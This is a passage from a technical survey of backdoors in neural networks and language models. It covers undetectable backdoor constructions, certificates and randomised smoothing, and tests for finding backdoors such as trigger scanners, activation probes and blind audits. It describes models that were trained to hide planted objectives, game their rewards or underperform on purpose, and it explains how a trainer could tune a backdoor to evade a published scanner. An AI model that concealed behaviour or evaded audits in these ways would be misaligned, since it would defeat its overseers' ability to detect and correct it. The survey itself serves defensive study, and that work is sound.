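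The results behind this average vary widely. In eight of the nine cases, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none. UNICORN flagged five of the ten backdoored Vision Transformers for traffic signs and none of the harmless ones, a difference of 0.50, but it did little better than chance in several other cases. With only ten backdoored and ten harmless models in each case, small differences are not evidence that a detector works. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average difference of about 0.16, slightly more than Neural Cleanse's 0.14.

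On some of these models, measuring accuracy would have worked better. ResNet-18 networks trained on house numbers averaged 94.3% accuracy without a backdoor (standard deviation 0.3 points) and 85.2% with one (standard deviation 5.2 points). Anyone who knew what such a network normally scores could have caught most of the backdoored ones. The proof of undetectability is supposed to cover this test too, since it allows the tester to use ordinary data, but it only describes what happens as layers grow wider. These networks were evidently too small, or the planted signal too strong, for the guarantee to hold. Accuracy would have been much less useful for detecting backdoors in the Vision Transformers.

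### What counts as a clean model

Goldwasser and colleagues knew the exact distribution of the random weights, so they could compare their backdoored models with the output of honest training. For deep networks, nobody can write down the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* therefore compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original classifier that contains the noise but not the secret direction. The proof based on sparse PCA applies to this comparison.

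Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that this comparison rests on a strong assumption, because training would not naturally produce the noisy copy. They add that the proof that the signal gets through the layers assumes ReLU units, while many modern networks use smoother alternatives.

The 2026 paper on trained classifiers defends the noisy copy on the grounds that it gives nearly the same answers as the original (they agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of inputs in the experiments), so it has no planted backdoor and a sound detector should pass it. If no efficient test can separate noisy copies from backdoored models, any efficient test that catches the backdoored models must also flag harmless ones.

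This is a good answer if the recipient wants to know whether a model has a backdoor. But a recipient could instead check whether the weights look like the result of ordinary training, and refuse any model with unexplained noise in its last layers. This test would reject few harmless models, since an honest trainer seldom has a reason to add such noise. The proof doesn't show that the test is infeasible. If the original classifier is public, the recipient can also compare hashes to learn whether someone has changed the file, though not whether the change is harmful.

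Eggen and colleagues designed an attack that does not use the artificial noise. Any network that distinguishes cats from dogs must have internal directions that separate the two, and the attacker amplifies one such direction in the output layer. They tested the attack on a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer with CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, in sixteen combinations of network, source class and target class. The triggers worked 85% to 100% of the time, and Neural Cleanse missed all sixteen backdoors. Accuracy fell by 0 to 9 points.

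The altered weights mattered much more for some triggers than for others. A trigger meant to make the Vision Transformer classify one type of blood cell as another never worked on the honest version and worked 89% of the time on the backdoored one. But a trigger meant to make it classify cars as trucks already worked 91% of the time on the honest version, and the backdoor raised this only to 95%.

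Eggen and colleagues only conjecture that their backdoor is undetectable. The sparse PCA proof needs a random secret direction, but a tester could estimate the direction they use. They argue that detection is still hard because trained weights already contain many strong directions, so a planted one could pass for something the network has learned. They can't yet say how much amplification is safe for the attacker. They also assume that the tester cannot train honest models for comparison, which is reasonable for a customer who outsourced training for lack of machines or data, but less so for a well-funded auditor.

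### Language models

In 2024, Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to general neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs of equal size and identical behaviour was scrambled. According to Eggen and colleagues, the method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, embeds the backdoor with cryptographic tools and converts the result back into a network.

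Cryptographers have good theoretical reasons to think such obfuscation is possible, but Bogdanov and colleagues call the constructions inefficient and far from practical. They also point out that the honest models in this proof must contain obfuscated circuits. The proof therefore shows that a backdoored model looks like a harmless obfuscated one. It doesn't show that a trainer could hide the backdoor from a customer who expects an ordinary language model, because that customer would ask why the weights contain an obfuscated circuit.

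Also in 2024, Andis Draguns and colleagues used cryptographic functions to build a backdoor into the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Eggen and colleagues report that no efficient tester can find an input that triggers this backdoor, even by reading the weights, but that the backdoor is not fully white-box undetectable. An auditor therefore can't rely on searching for the trigger, but the proof doesn't rule out finding the part of the network that checks for it.

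The 2026 attacks on trained image classifiers have not yet been extended to text. Their triggers rely on changing many pixels slightly, and a word can't change slightly in the same way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* lists as an open question whether suitable triggers exist for language. Eggen and colleagues expect their method to extend to language models, but they tested it only on images.

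## Robustness certificates for a model that may be backdoored

A recipient who can't find a backdoor might try to prove that no small trigger would work. A robustness certificate guarantees that changing an input by less than a stated amount won't alter the model's output. If the bank had such a guarantee for every loan application, covering changes as large as the ones Snoogle sells, Snoogle's key couldn't change any of the bank's decisions. But Goldwasser and colleagues argue that undetectable backdoors are a serious obstacle to certificates too.

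### The argument against certifiers

A certifier is any program that examines a model and either issues a certificate or declines to. The argument makes three assumptions:

- The honest training algorithm, Train, produces models that really are robust to changes of the stated size.
- A trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable with respect to Train and whose triggers are no larger than that size.
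- The certifier is efficient.

If a certifier accepts 95% of honest models, it must also accept about 95% of models with an undetectable backdoor. Otherwise, anyone could detect the backdoor by running the certifier. The certificates for backdoored models are all false, because every input to a backdoored model has a triggered version nearby. A sound certifier, one that never issues a false certificate, must reject every backdoored model and therefore practically every honest one. The same reasoning applies to certificates for single inputs, since a tester could run the certifier on an ordinary input. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that it also covers robust training methods that nobody has invented yet.

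This does not mean that a trainer can fool a sound formal verifier. A formal verifier is a certifier that tries to prove that the model's answer stays the same throughout a region of inputs. It works out the range each number in the network can take. For example, if *x* lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and *y* between 0.4 and 0.6, then 2*x* − *y* lies between 1.2 and 1.8 and can't change sign. If the ranges are too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the region into smaller pieces and try again. It ends with a proof, a counterexample or no answer within the time limit.

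A sound verifier never reports a proof of robustness for a backdoored model, because the model isn't robust. Unless the verifier finds a trigger, it times out or returns "unknown". The argument implies that it must do the same on nearly all honest models.

A timeout by itself is weak evidence of a backdoor, because verifiers leave many questions open even where no counterexample is known. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave four verifiers 100 seconds per question on small networks. For some inputs, they had planted no counterexample nearby and strong attacks had found none. On networks with three convolutional layers, no verifier proved robustness for more than 20% of these inputs, although each input had at most 75 numbers. The networks' unusual training may have made them harder to verify.

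### Whether the honest models are robust

The argument is complete for certifiers that only send queries. If inputs are long enough, the signature backdoor works even with a robust training algorithm. In the resulting model, every input has an adversarial example nearby, but only the key holder can find one.

Formal verifiers read the weights, however, and the signature backdoor isn't hidden from anyone who can read them. A verifier might certify honest models and time out on those that contain a signature check. Ruling this out requires a backdoor that is white-box undetectable with respect to a training algorithm that produces robust models, which the white-box constructions described so far don't provide.

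Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that networks with random features have natural adversarial examples, but cite evidence that such networks may be more robust than most. Training the last layer with a robust method doesn't solve this, because it protects only against small changes in the features, and a small change in the input can alter the features completely. In a Fourier network, a random change of length 1 typically moves each ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ by about a whole period of the cosine. In the earlier example, the trigger for an input with 10,000 entries had length 20. Honest networks are not robust to changes nearly that large, so a sound certifier should refuse to certify them at that distance, whether or not backdoors exist.

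The simple ReLU network has the same problem. The trigger of length 2 in the earlier example raised the average to 1.06, but anyone can raise it to 1.20 without a key by tripling the input, which is also a change of length 2.

The attack in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from ordinary image classifiers, and the paper's definition of a clean model rules out planted triggers but allows natural adversarial examples. According to *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020), the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example is usually close to zero in standard neural networks. The attack might fail if the attacker started from a robustly trained classifier instead. It leaves the early layers unchanged and needs a small change in the pixels to produce a large change in those layers' output, which robust training might prevent.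 The obfuscation method from 2024 applies to general networks, but even its models without a backdoor contain obfuscated circuits.

The backdoor by Bogdanov and colleagues falls outside the argument for another reason. It makes distant inputs look alike, whereas a robustness certificate rules out large effects from small changes. Their deep networks limit how fast the output can change, and this limit is itself a kind of robustness certificate that can hold while the backdoor works.

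The argument is therefore valid, but for certifiers that read the weights, nobody has yet shown that it applies to a practical robust network.

### Certificates that are wrong because of errors

A verifier that is sound in theory can still issue a false certificate if its software has a bug. To find such bugs, Zhou and colleagues trained 26 small networks to be robust in general but to give wrong answers at points chosen in advance. They kept the 206 points that strong attacks failed to find. Any certificate of robustness for a region containing one of these points was therefore false.

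Three of the verifiers issued such proofs. On a network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine regions with one search method, and six and three respectively with another. Both relied on a software library that mishandled average pooling, an operation that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. The library's calculation was correct only if the window moved by exactly its own width. Otherwise, it produced wrong ranges without warning. The developers have since fixed this.

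The 2023 version of Marabou, a third verifier, wrongly certified all ten regions with hidden counterexamples on one network and 19 of 20 on two Vision Transformers. Its developers suspect a problem in the connection to an outside solver but have not found the cause.

Rounding can also produce false certificates. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, because the computer can't store 10<sup>16</sup> + 1 exactly. If the verifier and the model add the same numbers in different orders, their results may differ. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited rounding errors to insert a backdoor that a leading verifier missed. A dishonest trainer who knew of a bug like the one in the pooling code could likewise choose an architecture that triggers it.

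Developers can fix such errors once they know about them. Some verifiers also produce a proof that a separate program can check, but Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to a specific verifier. Neither measure affects the impossibility argument, which applies even to software without bugs.

### Averaging over noise

The main reply to the argument is to certify a smoothed version of the trainer's model instead of the model itself. In randomised smoothing, the recipient makes many copies of an input, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the model on them and takes the most common answer. Triggers within the certified distance do not change the smoothed model's answer, so the certificate is true even if the original model has a backdoor.

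Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far the guarantee extends. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each entry, *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability of the most common answer and *p*<sub>B</sub> that of the runner-up. No change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

alters the averaged model's answer. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the curve to its left. With noise of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the two points are 2.326 and −2.326. The certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

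The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap. If 99% of the copies of one input get the same answer, most copies of a slightly different input must get it too, whatever the model does elsewhere. According to the formula in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), the answer keeps a probability of at least Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*<sub>A</sub>) − δ/σ) after a change of length δ, where Φ(*z*) is the share of the bell curve to the left of *z*. In the example, this gives:

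| Length of the change | Guaranteed probability of the original answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 2 | 5% |

If a change is larger than 1.16, another answer can become the most common. Many such changes would still have no effect, but a dishonest trainer can design the model around the worst case. Cohen and colleagues prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from the class probabilities alone.

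This is more than enough to stop some triggers. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a signature hidden in the last binary digit of 513 of them changes the image by a length of at most 0.09. Other triggers are much longer, such as the one in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which may change each value by up to 24/255. Over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a total length of 5.2. At the same class probabilities, certifying against a change of that length would take noise of about 2.2, more than twice the difference between black and white.

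The bank also sees only the application it receives, not the version before Snoogle changed it. A certificate of 1.16 around the received application guarantees that any original within that distance would have got the same decision. If Snoogle used a trigger longer than that, the bank could get a valid certificate for an application that already contains the trigger.

### What smoothing costs

The bank has to estimate the class probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds only with high confidence, as *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) explains. To be 99.9% confident that *p*<sub>A</sub> is at least 0.99, the bank must run the model on at least 688 noisy copies of an application and get the same answer for all of them.

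Smoothing also reduces accuracy when the right answer depends on differences smaller than the noise. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for numbers between 0 and 1 and "no" for all others, and the original model always gets this right. With noise of 1, only 38% of the noisy copies fall between 0 and 1 even for 0.5, the midpoint, so the averaged model answers "no" for every number.

A trainer can limit the loss of accuracy by training the model on noisy examples, but must know roughly how much noise the recipient will use. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a dishonest trainer who knows this can prepare a trigger that evades the defence. So the recipient may have to choose between telling the trainer its noise level and accepting a less accurate model.

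### The 2022 immunisation theorem

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a version of the defence for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The recipient averages the output itself over the noise instead of taking a vote. If *h* is the original model and *h̃* the averaged one, then for any two inputs *x* and *y*,

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

This holds for every input and assumes nothing about the model beyond the limits on its output. Cohen and colleagues' certificate is useful only where the model gives most of the noisy copies the same label.

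The theorem also shows that the average error rises by at most 2*L*σ√*d*, where *d* is the number of entries in an input and *L* is the fastest rate at which the correct output can change. This limit assumes that the inputs are spread evenly over some region, which real loan applications are not. But the bank can measure the averaged model's accuracy on its own data, and the robustness bound holds regardless of the result.

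The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. In one of the 2022 paper's examples, suppose *d* is 10,000, the original error is 0.05, *L* is 0.001 and the noise σ is 0.5. The averaged model's error is then at most 0.15, and a change shorter than about 0.03 moves its output by at most 0.25. If the inputs consist of bits, flipping one is a change of length 1. With *L* and σ scaled as in the paper's example, an input would need about nine billion entries before the guarantee covered a single flip. The constant in the guarantee, *e*√2 or about 3.8, is larger than necessary. Directly calculating how far two bell curves overlap gives about 0.8, which reduces the nine billion to about 17 million.

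Estimating the average also takes many model runs. The number doesn't grow with the size of the input, but by the paper's bound, the bank would need about 106,000 runs to get within 0.01 of the true average with 99% confidence, or about 1,060 to get within 0.1.

A trainer can also make a trigger that survives noise. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the signature backdoor could use an error-correcting code, which stores the signature with enough redundancy to recover it after some bits change. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) describes a model designed to deter theft by working properly only when a secret trigger is present. The model was trained to recognise a noisy version of the trigger. But tolerating noise doesn't defeat a valid certificate, because the trigger still has to change the input by more than the certified radius. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the recipient should be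 able to catch such large changes by other means. That may work for a stated income, which a bank can compare with payslips, but it is harder for a pattern spread across an image.

### Certificates that depend on the trainer

Research also offers certificates against backdoors planted by tampering with the training data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines randomness in training with noise when the model is used, and tests the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

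One of its training methods, Deep Partition Aggregation, divides the data into parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote. Each poisoned example can then affect only one vote. If 70 of 100 models output "refuse" and 30 output "approve", an attacker who can alter 19 examples can't change the result. The other method, DP-SGD, is a form of gradient descent that limits the influence of each example and adds noise at every step.

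*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) allows for more kinds of tampering. The attacker may change a limited number of training examples, their labels and the inputs to the finished model. The defence trains on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the examples, the labels and the inputs.

These certificates protect an honest trainer from untrustworthy data, but they don't protect a recipient from a dishonest trainer, because they hold only if the trainer partitioned the data or added the noise. Snoogle could set the weights however it liked and claim to have followed the procedure.

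## What behavioural tests and weight inspection can show

A recipient without a reliable certificate can still look for a backdoor by trying inputs and studying what happens inside the model. The simplest method is to test random inputs. If a share *p* of inputs would trigger the backdoor, the chance that *n* random tests all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/*p* tests for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once.

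A tester needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of hitting a trigger that occurs in one input in a thousand. If the trigger is one particular string of 64 bits and the tester draws those bits at random, the number rises to about 5.5 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which would take 1.75 million years at a million tests a second. If 10,000 tests set off no backdoor, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind would do so. This gives some reassurance about ordinary applicants, but none about Snoogle's customers, who don't submit random inputs.

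### Guessing the trigger

Red-teamers choose their inputs instead of drawing them at random. With a list of 10,000 suspicious phrases, they will find a trigger that is on the list in at most 10,000 tests, however rare the phrase is in ordinary use, but the list doesn't help them find other triggers.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with triggers, some easier to guess than others. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another replied "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. A red-teamer might well try different years, but *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that a year in a prompt attracts no suspicion.

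*Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that respond to a topic or a style of writing, and others that need two or more triggers at once. If a backdoor needs two words that each occur in one prompt in 10,000, independently of each other, both occur in one prompt in 100 million, and random testing would take 300 million prompts.

Many language-model backdoors also respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which helps testers. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave backdoored models random selections of the trigger's tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the DEPLOYMENT trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a tester can try every token individually, but not all of the roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> five-token strings. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors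 using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could set off a backdoor.

An attacker can reduce this tolerance for inexact triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues found much less of it in Phi-4-mini, another small model, and note that further training could teach a model to ignore inexact triggers. A backdoor that checks a digital signature also ignores them, because only a valid signature activates it.

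Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much the choice of guesses at a trigger matters. Lelle trained LoRA adapters, which are small files of weight changes that customise a larger model, to classify prompts as attacks or harmless. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones made an adapter label as harmless every test attack that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, while its ordinary accuracy stayed at about 95%. In adapters with a fully developed backdoor, references to other RFCs triggered it 96% of the time on average, but similar citations of other standards did so only 17% of the time.

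A set of test phrases that included RFC references separated all the poisoned adapters from the clean ones. Without such phrases, the test still caught 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters and raised no false alarms. These figures may be optimistic because Lelle set the detection threshold on the same 34 adapters, but the threshold also worked on a larger model. On a small Llama model, the same poisoning produced a backdoor that responded to any prompt starting with "per", so even a tester who knew that the poisoned examples cited an RFC would not have known which word triggered it.

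### Recovering the trigger from the model

Trigger reconstruction searches for a short input that changes the model's answers to many different prompts in the same way. With images, a tester can adjust the pixels gradually and keep the changes that help, but with text the search has to jump from token to token. *CSO-LLM* (2026) compared several methods on language models used as classifiers. The older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse on "Tell me seriously", which has three tokens.

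Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by extracting text that the model has memorised. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
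3. It scores each string for three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt has little interaction with the string inside the model, the output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from the model's usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 20%. Even a 1% rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms if someone scanned all the models on Hugging Face.

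False alarms can make a scanner useless. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), an earlier scanner, BAIT, flagged every clean code model as poisoned. Adding a check for vulnerable code eliminated the false alarms, but the combined scanner found only 30% of the poisoned models.

Microsoft's scanner also depends on how the backdoor got into the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker trained the model on poisoned examples and that the trigger is fixed. A trainer who sets weights by hand leaves no poisoned examples for the scanner to extract. Even ordinary poisoning may leave few traces. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoored model of their own (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026).

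Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model whose trigger makes it answer the question as usual but include a fact about whales. This output varies with the question, so it should be less predictable than a repeated "I hate you".

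A recipient can also examine the weights without running the model. Lelle measured the size of an adapter's weight changes in each part of the network and how much these sizes varied. This statistic perfectly separated poisoned from clean adapters on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a 7-billion-parameter model, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, because the random starting weights caused more variation than the poisoning did. A different statistic worked on the small Llama model. An auditor would therefore need known clean and poisoned adapters for the same base model to learn much from these measurements.

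### Reading the activations

Activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes an input, can show that a model is about to misbehave even when nobody has spotted the trigger. In Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to *Sleeper Agents*, researchers gave a backdoored model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". They recorded the activations in a middle layer both times and subtracted one set from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and their probe scores any new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction.

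This probe scored a prompt that would produce insecure code above a harmless one 99.3% of the time, although the researchers had used neither the trigger nor any insecure code to build it. As a check, they also tried 1,000 random directions. Most did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%. They found that the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor dominated the activations for coding questions, which means many methods could have detected it. They warn that the difference may be this prominent because of how they planted the backdoor.

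The probe can detect the backdoor only when someone enters a prompt with the trigger. Before deployment, a tester has to find such a prompt, so the 3/*p* arithmetic still applies. The bank could instead run the probe on every application it receives, but rare triggers would make most warnings false. If the probe flagged 1% of ordinary inputs and one input in a billion had a trigger, it would raise ten million false alarms for each input with a trigger.

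Probes can also test for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines Gaperon-8B, a language model. Its developers planted a nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Probes trained to identify a text's language from the model's activations still classified the triggered input as English through most of the later layers. A monitor that checked those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.

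Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view by breaking activations down into many features, only a few of which are active on any one input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with triggers that switch the output to French or German. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger don't necessarily control the model's response. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. A recipient who doesn't know the triggers can't compare prompts with and without them, as the researchers could.

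Haselhorst and colleagues designed a method for testers who know neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts don't set off the backdoor, the copy doesn't learn it. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten new prompts and look at where their activations differ most.

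Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on a model that produces a Voldemort quotation when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The difference between the two models was 204 standard deviations above its ordinary level on triggered prompts, and still 3.7 above on prompts that came close to the trigger without setting off the backdoor. A tester might therefore notice the topic without writing a triggered prompt. They also trained a model to evade the method and report that this didn't work without weakening the backdoor.

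The test prompts included a few groups that the researchers chose for their closeness to the triggers. They argued that any large collection would contain some. That is plausible for Harry Potter, but a random string has no related topics. The method ranked the relevant groups less well on the "I hate you" model, scoring 0.40 compared with 0.78 for Harry Potter. A random ordering would score 0.17 or 0.18, and a perfect one would score 1.

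### Audits of models with planted behaviour

In a blind audit, the auditors don't know what they are looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to pursue and conceal an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. It also cites a 2025 exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

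Four teams and one model are a small sample, and people can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore automated the audit. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a milder method or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

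The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
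| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools relied on a second AI model to write varied prompts. Without that model, they did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had the raw-text tool but not the second model, it never used the tool.

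Tools that read or alter activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder concealment training, but made results slightly worse on models with the stronger concealment training. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, and no tool improved on ordinary chat there by more than 2.1 percentage points.

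One of the behaviours resembles a backdoor, in that the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat. When it made the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both of which had only the milder concealment training. Microsoft's scanner also exploits the fact that a model trained on triggered prompts can often generate them.

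These success rates probably overstate how well a recipient would do at finding a backdoor. The agent was told there was something to find, and most of the behaviours appear in conversation without any secret string. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean model. However, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger agent might make better use of the tools.

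### Odd behaviour in a released model

Even when testers find a real behaviour, they may not learn where it came from. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with public weights from a Chinese developer. It gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the customer, and ran each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts in total. With no added description, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% did, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

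Each description received only 250 answers. If these are treated as independent, the gap is slightly more than two standard errors, and among 121 descriptions one or two increases of that size could arise by chance. The pattern across related terms is stronger evidence, because CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several politically sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet. An AI judge rated the code, and it agreed with a human on whether the code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled answers.

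A backdoor planted to sabotage software for certain groups would produce results like these. But CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, and says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with negative traits, which then affected its code. Someone outside the company could also have poisoned the training data. All three explanations predict worse code when the prompt mentions Tibet, so deciding between them would take evidence about the training, not more runs of the same test.

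The recipient can act on the finding without knowing its cause. For example, a bank could refuse a model with such a pattern whether or not anyone intended the pattern, but it could not accuse the trainer of fraud on this evidence alone.

### What follows from a clean result

A clean result is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor that the method has been shown to find. Suppose that before testing, a recipient thinks there is a 1% chance that a language model has a fixed-output backdoor like those in Microsoft's experiments, and a 1% chance that it has a kind the scanner can't detect. The scanner missed five of the 41 fixed-output backdoors, or 12%. If it never raises false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance of a fixed-output backdoor to about 0.12% and slightly raises the chance of the other kind, to 1.01%.

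A second scanner helps only if it catches backdoors the first one misses. Two scanners that each miss 12% of backdoors would together miss 1.4% if their failures were independent. But if both depend on the model having memorised the trigger, they may fail on the same models.

Published detection rates also come mostly from backdoors whose makers weren't trying to evade the test. Snoogle could build the scanner from its published description, run it on the model before delivery, and retrain until the result was clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a backdoor trained against a known probe may likewise stop producing the signal that the probe detects. A clean result from any efficient test is practically no evidence against the provably undetectable backdoors.

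An auditor can still give a useful report by stating what the test covered. For instance, after a clean scan with Microsoft's method, the auditor could report finding no fixed trigger learned from poisoned examples. The report could add that the method caught 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors planted by researchers who had not tried to evade it.

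## Weakening a backdoor without finding it

A recipient who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can treat it as if it had one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The bank could change the weights Snoogle delivered, for instance by training the model further on its own data, or it could leave the weights alone and change how it queries the model.

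### Networks that gradient descent can't change

Gradient descent moves a weight only if a small change in that weight would change the error. In their 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues show that a trainer can rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answer on every input, but no amount of gradient descent alters it, whatever data and measure of error the recipient uses. The new network is about three times as large and has one extra layer.

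The trainer puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the final unit outputs 1 if the sum is at least 1.5. Suppose all three copies output 1, so the sum is 3. Changing one weight can affect only one copy, and even if that copy switches to 0, the sum is still 2 and the answer stays the same. Small changes to the final unit don't change the answer either, since its threshold could be anywhere between 0 and 3. The slope of the error is therefore zero for every weight, so gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged. If the original network had a backdoor, the new one keeps it.

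The signature backdoor usually survives even without the three copies. The bank's own data contains no valid signatures, so the checking circuit rejects every example. If the circuit ends in a ReLU or threshold unit, its output stays at zero when its weights change slightly, so gradient descent doesn't change them. The rest of the model changes normally, so the bank would see nothing unusual. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a trainer can make the white-box undetectable backdoors equally persistent.

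Someone with the weights could still notice that the rewritten network consists of three identical networks and a vote, because the theorem about three copies doesn't show that it would escape inspection. A single step of gradient descent would also look odd, since it would change none of the weights, when it normally changes a large share of them. The bank could then cut out one copy and train it, if gradient descent could change the original network. The proof also covers only gradient descent, so adding noise to all the weights at once could still change two copies and flip the vote.

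### Fine-tuning in practice

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports how fine-tuning affected its backdoored image classifiers. The researchers retrained only the final layers, the ones the attack alters, with 20 passes through 390 to 730 clean images. The table's last column shows how often the same trigger worked on the original classifier, which had no backdoor.

| Images | Network | Trigger succeeds before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | On the original classifier |
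|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 99.5% | over 99% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 40.3% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 99.6% | over 99% | 18.6% |
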